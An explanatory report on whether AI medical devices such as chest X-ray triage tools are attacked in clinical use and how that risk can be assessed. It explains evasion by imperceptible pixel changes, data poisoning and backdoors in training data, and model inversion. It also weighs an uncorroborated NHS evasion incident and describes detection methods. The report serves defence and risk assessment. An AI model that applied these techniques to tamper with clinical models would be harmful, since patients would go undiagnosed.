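# Cyberattacks on AI medical devices: whether they happen in clinics, and how manufacturers judge the risk

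## What is an AI medical device, and what does it mean to attack its AI?

An AI-enabled medical device is a product that regulators treat as a medical device and in which a trained model produces some of the output, for example by flagging a suspicious scan. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes by working through past cases. Such a device has the ordinary weaknesses of networked software and others that come from the model. An attacker may be able to cause errors by altering the model's input, corrupt the cases used to train it, or use its output to find out about the patients behind those cases. Regulators ask manufacturers to guard against these attacks as well as ordinary hacking.

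### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, which depends on what the maker intends it to do. Congress has excluded several kinds of health software from that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists administrative programs, wellness apps with no connection to disease, electronic patient records, and software that only stores, transfers or displays certain data. Software that advises clinicians can also be excluded if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can check the basis of each recommendation. A program that analyses X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung is still a device. It may run on a general-purpose computer, in which case regulators call it "software as a medical device",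 or be part of a machine such as a scanner.

The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to a consultancy's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The trade press reported 1,451 for the end of 2025 from an earlier version, slightly more than the 1,433 pre-2026 decisions in the September list. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 in a copy they downloaded in March. Each entry is one marketing authorisation, so a product that goes back to the FDA in a new version can appear twice, and an entry is not evidence that any hospital uses the device. The list also misses some devices because the agency compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, according to the FDA's *Artificial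 Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page.

Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 radiology devices on the September list, about three quarters of the total. Cardiology was second with 154. Hospitals digitised their images early, and finding a known abnormality in an image is a task that is easy to specify. According to Lee and Youn, radiology's share of authorisations fell slightly, from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

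Nearly all the devices (1,553) were cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Mesko, none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model. None is therefore currently vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, though the FDA collected comments in 2026 on how to regulate generative devices.

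### The path of an image and the path of the training data

To see where an attack could happen, suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray tool that looks for pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung, which can make it collapse) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and moves suspected cases up the radiologists' reading list. The FDA cleared a similar real product, qXR-PTX-PE from the Indian company Qure.ai, in August 2023, and another, SmartChest from the company Milvue, in May 2024.

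A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the machine saves it in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file goes to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores the hospital's scans and passes them to other software. The PACS sends a copy to the AI server, which may be in the hospital or in a cloud company's data centre. There the model converts the pixel values into a score for each condition, and the software compares each score with a cut-off that the manufacturer chose. The server sends a short result back to the PACS, such as "suspected finding". In Milvue's tests, this took SmartChest a little over 2 seconds on a local server and about 28 on a cloud server. The hospital's worklist program then puts flagged cases at the top, and a radiologist opens them first.

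The federal rule for this type of software, reproduced by FindLaw, limits the harm a wrong result can do. It defines the software as a device that does not remove cases from the queue or point to a spot on the image, and normal reading remains the default for every case. SmartChest supplies a label but does not reorder the list itself; the sorting happens in a later step. If the chest X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung, a radiologist still reads the X-ray, but later than ideal. A false alarm makes other patients wait longer because their scans move down the list.

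To supply the training data, hospitals had copied old X-rays from their archives months or years earlier and sent them to the manufacturer. Each X-ray needed a label recording whether it showed an effusion or a pneumothorax. The manufacturer used some of the images to tune the model's weights and held others back to check that the model also worked on X-rays it hadn't been trained on. SmartChest's training set had 9,560 images from four French institutions: 7,412 with no findings, 1,435 with an effusion and 713 with a pneumothorax. For qXR-PTX-PE, 74% of the training data came from India and under 4% from the United States. Both companies tested their products on American X-rays from sites that had supplied no training data.

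This second path ends in a file of weights, which the manufacturer installs on the hospital's AI server. The two paths meet there.

### Where each attack would happen

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion, data poisoning and model inversion among the threats, the National Law Review reported. For fuller definitions, most people use *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It sorts attacks by timing (during training or after deployment) and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

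**Evasion** means altering the data that goes into a finished model so that it returns a wrong result. The usual formula is:

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the X-ray as a list of pixel values, f is the finished tool, and f(x) is its result, "flag" or "no flag". The attacker adds d, a list of small changes, one for each pixel. The double bars stand for the size of d, and e is the upper limit on that size. A common measure of size is the biggest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, e = 2 then means that no pixel becomes more than two steps lighter or darker, which a person would be unlikely to notice. The formula therefore describes a change that is too small to matter to a human reader but still flips the result. The limit is needed because without it, swapping in another patient's X-ray would satisfy the definition.

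A simplified model whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels helps explain why such small changes have any effect. Random specks hardly change the score, since some raise it and others lower it. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the score, and these effects add up across an image of 250,000 pixels. Real models are more complicated, but a similar effect probably accounts for part of their weakness.

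For the chest X-ray tool, an attacker would carry out evasion by altering the image somewhere between the X-ray machine and the AI server. If the change is made before the file reaches the PACS, the radiologist sees the altered image too. A change made between the PACS and the AI server affects only the copy that the model processes, and the radiologist still opens the original.

**Data poisoning** is an attack on the training path that corrupts the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. A dishonest employee at a hospital that contributes data, or an intruder at the manufacturer, could do this by adding X-rays, altering them or changing their labels. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases. They also describe backdoors, where the model works normally until an input contains a particular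 pattern. The attacker usually needs access to both paths for a backdoor, to plant the pattern in the training data and later put it into a patient's scan.

Rare conditions seem more vulnerable to altered training images. With numbers like SmartChest's, 71 altered images would make up a tenth of the pneumothorax examples but less than 1% of the training set.

An attacker might also tamper with the model's weights directly rather than with its data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and associate it with two situations. In one, a supplier of a model component inserts malicious code. The other is federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own premises and sends the manufacturer only the resulting changes to the weights.

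**Model inversion** means using a model's outputs or parameters to infer information about its training data, in the extreme case rebuilding something like a patient's X-ray. (Vassilev and colleagues call recovering the content of training data "data reconstruction".) **Membership inference** means working out only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Both attacks would happen at the AI server, where the two paths meet, or wherever someone has a copy of the weights. They expose the people at the other end of the training path, whose data trained the model, so an attack on an American hospital's copy of the tool could reveal something about patients in France.

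How much a person's membership in a dataset reveals depends on where the records came from. Milvue took its images from an unfiltered stream of examinations, so learning that a man was in such a set would show little more than that he once had a chest X-ray at one of four institutions. If a manufacturer had drawn every record from an HIV clinic, learning that he was in the set would reveal a diagnosis.

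All of these attacks are easier when the attacker knows more about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the results. Many attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would perform in the worst case. A laboratory result on [how hard it is to fool a model](#) means little unless the reader knows what kind of access the researchers assumed.

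### Break-ins and accidental failures

Most cyberattacks do not involve the model. Ransomware that encrypts the AI server's disk stops the flags from arriving, but the same attack would work on a server that runs no AI. An intruder who controls the AI server could also change "no finding" to "suspected finding" on its way back to the PACS. The radiologist would then get a wrong flag, as after a successful evasion, even though the model had worked correctly. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity.

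Attacks on the model are defined by their method, so they can also aim to stop a service. Some poisoning makes a model too inaccurate to use, and researchers have built inputs that make a model use far more time or energy than normal.

False data injection, in which someone feeds a device wrong measurements through a compromised sensor, connection or linked system, is a borderline case. If an intruder replaces a patient's X-ray with a healthy person's, the tool correctly reports a healthy chest. The attack doesn't exploit a weakness in the model, and a conventional program would fail in the same way. An attack can also involve more than one category, because an attacker who wants to alter images inside a hospital network generally has to break into the network first, and may then have simpler ways of doing harm.

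Models also go wrong without an attacker. In its own tests, SmartChest missed about 7 in every 100 pneumothoraces. Performance can also get worse after release through data drift, which the FDA's glossary of digital health terms describes as a change over time in the data a deployed model receives. For example, a hospital may buy a new X-ray machine or begin to treat patients older than those in the training set. On the reading list, these failures look the same as an attack, because in both cases a sick patient has no flag. A hospital can therefore infer almost nothing about the cause from a single miss.

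### Locked and updated models

A locked model does not change after release unless the manufacturer issues an update. Other models keep learning from the cases they process. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI software it had authorised up to then typically had locked algorithms.

Locking a model leaves fewer opportunities to poison it because the model doesn't train on the images it receives in use. If the chest X-ray tool is locked, an intruder could send it corrupted X-rays every day for a year without changing its weights. A model that kept learning on site would train on those X-rays. To poison a locked model, an attacker has to reach the manufacturer's data before release or before the next update, and the manufacturer's tests then have to miss the damage.

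Updates reopen that opportunity, and US rules have made them easier. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such plans. A plan can cover retraining on new data, some of which might come from hospitals that use the device, but the manufacturer still decides when to release a new version.

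Locking a model does not protect it against evasion or the privacy attacks. It may even make evasion easier, since an attacker can work against a model that stays the same for two years. If corrupted data got in before release, its effects stay in the model until the next update.

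## Has the AI in a working medical device ever been attacked, and would anyone know?

Published studies of incident records contain no confirmed attack on the AI in a medical device in clinical use, whether by evasion, poisoning or inversion. One web page describes in detail an evasion attack at an unnamed hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS), but nobody has corroborated it. There are good reasons to doubt that hospitals usually notice such attacks or report them, so the lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring.

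### What counts as a confirmed case

A reasonable test for a confirmed attack has three conditions. The device must be identifiable and in clinical use, which rules out experiments on a copy of a model. Someone must have deliberately tampered with the model's data or behaviour, which rules out accidents, as well as ransomware that stops an AI server along with everything else on the network. The hospital, the manufacturer or a public authority must have confirmed what happened.

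This test will miss some real attacks. If a hospital and its supplier found altered scans and dealt with them privately, the case would fail the third condition. But a looser test would count unexploited software flaws and stories that no one can check.

### What the public records contain

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Most came from a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The usual complaints were misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings. Babic and colleagues describe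 no attack among the reports.

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions. The most common problem was poor image quality (421 reports), and another 103 reports concerned false negatives. In 295 reports, the problem field contained no information. The researchers were looking for security problems and had good reason to highlight an attack, but their examples of adverse events don't include one.

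Mitra and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 218 (over 80%) concerned data acquisition, the step at which a device gets its input and at which false data injection happens. The high share probably doesn't reflect hidden attacks. In 203 of the 218, the machine captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults such as overheating or a scanner arm that moved by itself. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Only 15 reports (6% of the total) involved data that arrived with errors, such as an image with a part cut off. If any of the 266 events was an attack on a model's input, it is probably among those 15.

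Recalls show a similar pattern. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. They combined MAUDE with 179 safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Among the recalled devices, the most common problems were with how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10). MedTech Dive reported that 60 devices in a larger set of 950 had 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Categories this broad could conceal an attack, since a successful evasion would also be a diagnostic error.

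Some recalls do concern security. Mitra and colleagues found two for insulin pumps, one of which warned that a stranger nearby might be able to connect to a pump wirelessly and change its settings. Both recalls concerned possible attacks, and neither is evidence that one had happened. The same is true of the advisories on medical equipment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In earlier work, members of Mitra's team extracted 140 government vulnerability records from 1999 to 2018 that seemed to relate to medical devices. For 18 of the vulnerabilities, someone had published a working method of attack, which makes an attack easier but doesn't show that a hospital has suffered one. The records also end before the FDA had authorised most of today's AI devices.

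Two other collections cover AI specifically. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of harm from AI systems, largely from the news. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes case studies of both real incidents and exercises by security researchers, so a medical entry there could be an exercise. Neither collection can include an attack that nobody has publicised. The count of zero is based on published studies of MAUDE, recalls and vulnerability records, without an entry-by-entry search of these two collections or the current FDA and CISA listings, so any of them could contain a case that changes it.

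Surveys can pick up incidents that never reached the news. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners across industries and found that evasion and poisoning do happen, though less often than ordinary security incidents. They believed theirs was the first published estimate of such incidents outside media coverage. The survey is the best evidence that companies sometimes experience attacks on AI without the public finding out. It doesn't add to the count of attacks on medical devices, because the answers don't identify a device or include confirmation from a hospital.

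There are no confirmed cases of **evasion**, and one uncorroborated claim. There are also no confirmed cases of **data poisoning**, **model inversion** or membership inference, and no claims as detailed as the one about evasion. For model inversion and membership inference, the lack of cases is even weaker evidence that no attacks have happened, because a device can leak information about its training data and still work perfectly, leaving no malfunction or injury to report to the FDA. A privacy attack would be more likely to come to light through a data-protection regulator, if at all.

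### The claim about an NHS trust

The one detailed claim comes from AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned web page from May 2026. According to this account, an intruder got into the software that passes images from the PACS to a chest X-ray AI system at a trust in the East of England, probably through a service account (a login that programs use). Over about six weeks, the intruder added a faint pattern to an estimated 340 to 400 X-rays on their way to the model. The pattern was the same on every affected image and changed no pixel by more than 4 steps on the scale of 255. It was meant to make the model return confident negative results for patients who had something wrong with them.

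According to the account, the supplier's monitoring detected an unusual spread in the model's scores in the fourth week. The supplier told the trust two weeks later. The trust then took the system offline and notified NHS England, the device regulator (the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, MHRA) and the data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office, ICO). Radiologists read every X-ray anyway, so the effect on patients seems to have been small.

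Much of this is plausible. NHS hospitals do use such tools. NHS England launched a programme in 2023 that funded 66 trusts to introduce AI for chest diagnostics, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. An attacker would also have good reason to choose the alleged point of entry, because a change made there doesn't appear in the radiologist's copy. Researchers have also built single patterns that fool a model on many different images.

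Two details fit less well. A pattern that produced confident negatives would push the model's scores towards 0, but the supplier supposedly noticed too many scores in the middle of the range. A pattern that only partly worked might do that, but then the attack was less effective than the account suggests. The account also dates the intruder's entry to two weeks before the first altered image, although the transfer software had little logging and the method of entry was still under investigation. The investigators could have had another source for the date. Neither detail shows that someone invented the story, but the account has no named author who could be asked to explain them.

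The more serious problem is the lack of any other source. AI Security Wire doesn't name the trust or the supplier, and it reproduces no document from either. General news and web searches turn up no statement from a trust, the MHRA, the ICO or NHS England, though they could miss a notice on one of those bodies' own sites. Regulators also often keep quiet about open investigations, so their silence doesn't disprove the story.

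An NHS data release, *Chest X-ray AI* (2026), may allow a partial check. It covers the number of chest X-rays AI processed at each trust each month up to 31 May 2026. If a trust in the East of England took its system offline that spring, its monthly count should drop. A drop could have other causes, such as a change of supplier, and a shutdown in the last days of May would barely show. But steady numbers at every trust in the region would be evidence against the story.

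The claim currently fails two of the three conditions, because the device cannot be identified and the claim has not been confirmed by the hospital, the manufacturer or an authority. It should not be counted unless one of them confirms it.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, the duty to report depends mainly on harm. Under the federal rules that Babic and colleagues summarise, a manufacturer must tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to do so, or 5 if it must act quickly to protect public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions.

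Suppose an attacker makes the chest X-ray tool miss a collapsed lung. The radiologist reads the X-ray an hour later than ideal, and the patient recovers. The hospital has no death or serious injury to report. The manufacturer may never hear about the miss, and if it does, it can reasonably answer that its tests showed the tool would miss some cases. No report reaches MAUDE, even though the hospital and the manufacturer have both followed the reporting rules.

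Anyone who does file a report must classify the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. None of these fits an attack well. The model may have processed its input exactly as its weights determine, which is hardly a malfunction in the usual sense. Ren and colleagues used a more detailed international scheme with 27 top-level categories, including software, output and communication problems. A reporter who already knew about an intrusion could probably find a suitable code in it, but one who knew only that the tool had missed a collapsed lung would choose something like "output".

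Babic and colleagues point out that many AI faults are visible only across a large group of patients. In their example, a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is faulty. MAUDE takes reports one event at a time, so it has no way to record a pattern across patients. An attack that slightly lowered a model's accuracy for a month would produce this kind of pattern.

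The reports also lack the details an investigator would need. An attack on one hospital should look like a cluster of similar errors there over a few weeks, but in the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined, the event's location was always left blank, and 32% gave no date. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), researchers reviewed 429 reports and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third, didn't contain enough information to tell. Investigators are very unlikely to be able to establish tampering from reports that don't show whether the AI was involved.

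Reporting is patchy in Britain too. Clinicians can report device problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but many don't know it covers AI devices, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. In September 2026, a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare recommended improving Yellow Card, the health technology site HTN reported. The government has since accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

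Some incidents go unreported for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a planned review, notes that staff may not connect the event with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work in places where people generally don't. Reports of data breaches also tend to stay inside the organisation. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 but referred only 409, about one in seven, to the ICO, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Organisations don't have to refer minor breaches, so the figure isn't necessarily evidence of concealment, but it does mean that a regulator's files give a very incomplete picture of what hospitals have found.

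### How an attack could pass for ordinary error

A single miss reveals almost nothing about its cause, and counting misses over a year may not help much either. A hospital that sees 200 cases of pneumothorax a year and uses a tool that misses 7% of them, roughly the rate for SmartChest in Milvue's tests, should expect about 14 misses. If an intruder caused five more, the total would rise to 19, but chance alone would produce 19 or more in about one year out of ten. Even a hospital that counted its misses would therefore have no strong reason to investigate.

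Reports of single errors don't help either. Mitra and colleagues list a 2024 MAUDE report about a heart monitor whose AI classified an episode of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, as false. Their short summary contains no sign of an attack, and ordinary error is by far the most likely explanation. But an attack with the same result would probably have led to much the same report.

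To tell the two apart, a hospital would need to keep the exact image that the model received, with the model's version and score. A technician could then subtract that image from the copy in the PACS, pixel by pixel. If the transfer software does not compress or resize images, the difference should be zero everywhere. If someone altered the model's copy on the way, the attacker's pattern would remain. A pattern like the one in the alleged NHS attack would be particularly easy to recognise because it would be the same for every affected patient.

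This comparison fails if the intruder changed the image before it reached the PACS, because the two copies would then match. A digital signature can reveal such a change. It is a code that a machine computes from the image and a secret key, and it no longer matches the image if even one pixel changes. AI Security Wire recommends signing images when the scanner takes them or when they enter the PACS, but only a signature made at the scanner would catch a change on the way to the PACS. The hospital would also need a log of which accounts had opened or changed files in the transfer folder.

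Monitoring a model's scores, as the supplier in the NHS story supposedly did, takes less effort but provides weaker evidence of an attack, because ordinary data drift also shifts the scores. Staff can treat a shift as a reason to check the images, if they were saved.

Evidence of data poisoning would be at the manufacturer or at a hospital that supplied training data, and could date from years before the device misbehaved. To tell a poisoned model from a badly trained one, an investigator would need dated copies of the training set and a record of who had added images or changed labels.

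Privacy attacks may leave no trace for a hospital to find. An attacker who sends images to the AI server will appear in its request log, though each request may look like normal use. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model's weights can run the whole attack on another computer. Someone might discover the theft, but probably not what the thief later learned about the patients.

### How much an empty record proves

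A simple calculation called the rule of three turns a count of zero into an upper limit. Let n be the number of device models at risk, p the chance that any one of them has suffered an attack, and q the chance that someone notices and publishes a given attack. If the devices are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no published case at all is:

(1 − pq)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of pq, the answer is close to:

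p = 3 / (n × q)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The trade press counted 1,451 authorisations at the end of 2025, which we use as n. If every attack became public, q would be 1 and the bound would be 3/1,451, or about 0.2%, which is about three device models. If only one attack in twenty became public, the bound would rise to about 4%, or 60 models. At that rate, even after 60 attacks there would be about a 5% chance that none had become public. Using the 1,614 entries on the September 2026 list instead makes little difference.

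No one has measured q, so one in twenty is only an illustration, though not an extreme one. NHS trusts refer one in seven data breaches to the ICO. If hospitals noticed one attack in three and reported those at the same rate, about one in twenty attacks would reach an authority, which might still not publish them. Ordinary errors are rarely reported either. Babic and colleagues found little more than one report per device over 14 years, although AI tools make mistakes routinely. Most of those mistakes are within the expected error rate, and no one has a duty to report them, but errors caused by an attacker could look the same.

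The other weak point is n, because not every authorised device is in use. In the NHS, 90% of the AI tools on trial have not got past the pilot phase, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. That figure isn't direct evidence about American hospitals, but it shows how far deployment can lag. If only a tenth of the 1,451 devices were in use, the bound would be ten times higher. The table gives the upper bound on the share of device models attacked so far, under different assumptions.

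| Share of attacks that someone notices and publishes | 1,451 devices at risk | 145 devices at risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2% | 2% |
| One in five | 1% | 10% |
| One in twenty | 4% | 41% |
| One in a hundred | 21% | No useful limit |

The formula also treats each device as a separate trial, which is unrealistic. An intruder in one manufacturer's cloud service could reach every hospital that uses it, and flaws in a widely used PACS could expose the products of many manufacturers at once. If the 1,451 devices amounted to 100 groups that were attacked or spared together, n would be 100, and the bound would be 3% even if every attack became public. If hardly any hospitals keep the images that their models receive, they would also tend to miss the same kinds of attack, and adding more hospitals to the calculation wouldn't help much.

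The chance of hearing about an attack also depends on what the attacker wants. At a 2026 radiology congress covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described how a future extortionist might corrupt a small part of a hospital's data and demand payment for a list of what was still reliable. An extortionist has to contact the hospital, so at least the hospital would know. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on attacks against healthcare AI, lists other motives. A patient might want a false positive to move up the waiting list for surgery, or a clinician might want one to justify billing for unnecessary treatment. These attackers would succeed only if nobody noticed, so the lack of reported attacks is better evidence against extortion than against fraud.

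There are still good reasons to think such attacks are rare. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners may worry little about attacks on AI because outsiders get so little access to the models companies use. This seems to apply to hospitals, where an outsider who has broken into the network can instead steal records or install ransomware, which are proven ways to make money. A dishonest clinician has easier options too. Chang and colleagues mention phantom billing, or charging for services the patient never received, which doesn't require tampering with a model. These arguments about access and motive are much stronger evidence that attacks are rare than the count of zero is.

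## Which cyber incidents do disrupt hospitals and their AI devices?

Most attacks known to have disrupted hospitals are ransomware or break-ins at their suppliers. Neither depends on AI, but both can make an AI device unusable by stopping the server it runs on, the PACS that sends it images, or a service from its manufacturer. Nobody has reported that an attacker changed a model's output in the cases below.

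### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files, and the attacker demands money for the key. Many ransomware groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. If an attacker encrypts the PACS rather than the AI server, the model still works but receives no images. Hospital staff who discover an intruder often disconnect the network to stop the damage spreading, which may also cut off a cloud-based AI tool.

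In all these situations the flags stop arriving. Whether anyone notices depends on the worklist program. If the program shows that the AI result is missing, radiologists know to return to their usual reading order. If the program marks only suspected cases, an X-ray the model never processed looks the same as one in which the model found nothing.

Researchers have measured how ransomware affects patients, but not the added effect of losing AI. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) linked a list of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks from 2016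 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

Looking only at patients admitted before the attack was sensible, because hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere. Later patients may therefore be healthier or sicker than usual, which would distort the comparison. The estimate is still statistical, so it can't identify which patients would have lived.

Hospitals near an attacked one receive its diverted patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego that were near an attacked health system but not part of it. During the attack, the median time in the waiting room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. An attack on one hospital can therefore create an unusual workload for the AI tools at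 a neighbouring hospital.

Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood result was one of several contributing factors.

Most AI devices are in radiology, and speakers at a 2026 imaging conference described radiology departments as particularly vulnerable targets (*Radiology vs. ransomware*, Healthcare in Europe, 2026). But when a whole department goes down, losing a triage tool is probably a small part of the harm. Radiologists who lose only the tool go back to reading X-rays in the order they would have used before the hospital bought it, but they may struggle to read them at all if they lose the PACS, the system that stores and displays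 the images. Losing the tool would matter more if the hospital had reduced its staffing because it relied on the AI.

### Attacks on manufacturers

Nine medical technology companies disclosed cyberattacks between January 1 and August 21, 2026, according to a MedTech Dive list reproduced by the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). Boston Scientific and NovoCure then disclosed incidents, bringing the total to eleven. Not all of these companies make devices; Baylor Genetics, for example, is a testing laboratory. The table lists seven of the cases for which the companies or the press described what the attacker reached.

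| Company | What the attacker reached | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| UFP Technologies (February) | Company data, with ransomware | Possible theft or destruction of data |
| Stryker (March) | Internal Microsoft systems | Some operations rescheduled; products unaffected |
| Intuitive Surgical (March) | Internal business applications | Customer and employee data exposed; surgical robots unaffected |
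| Medtronic (April) | Data in corporate IT systems | No effect found on products or patients |
| iRhythm (June) | A business application hosted by another company | Demand for money; patient data allegedly taken |
| Baylor Genetics (August) | Employee and patient information | More than 2.8 million people affected |
| Boston Scientific (August) | Internal IT systems | New remote monitoring of heart devices delayed |

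Digital Health Insights' *Medtech breaches keep hitting corporate IT, not devices* (2026) counted seven companies that disclosed attacks in the first half of the year and found that none of the attacks involved a compromised device. Attacks on office systems can still affect patients. One on Stryker, an American maker of surgical and hospital equipment, began on March 11 and stopped the company's ordering, manufacturing and shipping for weeks, MedTech Dive reported. Stryker acknowledged in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that some procedures planned for the week of March 16 had to be rescheduled because implants made for individual patients were late. It did not report any injuries.

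Stryker also owns care.ai, an AI platform for monitoring hospital rooms. The platform runs on Google's cloud, separately from the Microsoft systems that the attacker reached, and Stryker said it kept working normally. Stryker said that LIFENET, which sends heart recordings from ambulances to hospitals, also kept working normally. But the company had heard that some hospitals, or the suppliers of their ambulance records software, might have paused transmissions.

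A hospital that learns of an intruder at its supplier has good reason to block the connection until it knows more, so an AI device can realistically go out of service without anyone attacking it. If the chest X-ray tool ran in that supplier's cloud, its flags would stop that day and might not return until the hospital's security team was satisfied.

Most information about these incidents comes from the companies themselves, and their early statements can be wrong. Stryker first said it had no sign of malware, but on March 23 it disclosed that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands and hide. Its claim that the attack did not spread to customers is better supported, because the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which helped investigate, found no evidence that the attacker had entered customers' systems.

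Boston Scientific, which makes pacemakers and other heart implants, discovered an intrusion on August 25 that caused a network outage. According to its *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026), implants kept working, and patients who already had remote monitoring kept it, but clinics couldn't activate the monitoring equipment for newly implanted devices. A new insertable cardiac monitor, a small device under the skin that records irregular heart rhythms, still stored each episode, but the patient had to visit a clinic for staff to retrieve it.

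If an AI system reads such recordings from a central server, an outage like this cuts off its input. A dangerous rhythm that it might have detected earlier then goes unseen until the patient's next visit, even though the model itself has made no error. Boston Scientific did not report any harm from the delay. The American Hospital Association (AHA) later reported that remote activations could resume.

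The closest case to an attack on a maker of AI devices was the one on iRhythm, whose software uses AI to find irregular heart rhythms in recordings from a chest patch. Posttoday reported that the company noticed unauthorised activity on June 8, and that a day later someone demanded money in exchange for not releasing data that allegedly included patients' health information. The intruder had entered a business application, and the report mentions no change to the heart-monitoring software or its results.

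None of the 2026 attacks is known to have stopped a manufacturer's AI service for hospitals, but an earlier case suggests how one could. In April 2021, an attack on a cloud service run by Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy machines, led some American hospitals to postpone cancer treatment. The hospitals had the machines on site but depended on patient data in Elekta's cloud.

### The IntelePACS recall

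A flaw in a PACS is more worrying for an AI device than a break-in at a manufacturer's office, because the device gets its images from the PACS. In November 2026, Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, reported a recall of Intelerad's imaging software. The flaw could let an attacker take over an administrator's session, then change or delete patients' studies and lock out legitimate users.

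The FDA put the recall in Class 2, which it uses when a product could cause temporary or reversible harm, or when serious harm is possible but unlikely. Hospitals do not always have to stop using a recalled product. Here, Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches, and imaging could continue. Yesil's short account mentions no attack and no injured patient.

If someone did exploit the flaw, the effect on an AI tool would depend on timing. Deleting an X-ray before the PACS forwarded it would leave the model with no input, and altering it before then could give both the model and the radiologist a false image. But a PACS usually forwards new images within moments. An intruder who edited the archive later would not affect the AI result and would mislead only people who opened the stored image afterwards. A mismatch between the AI result and the image might then help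 expose the tampering.

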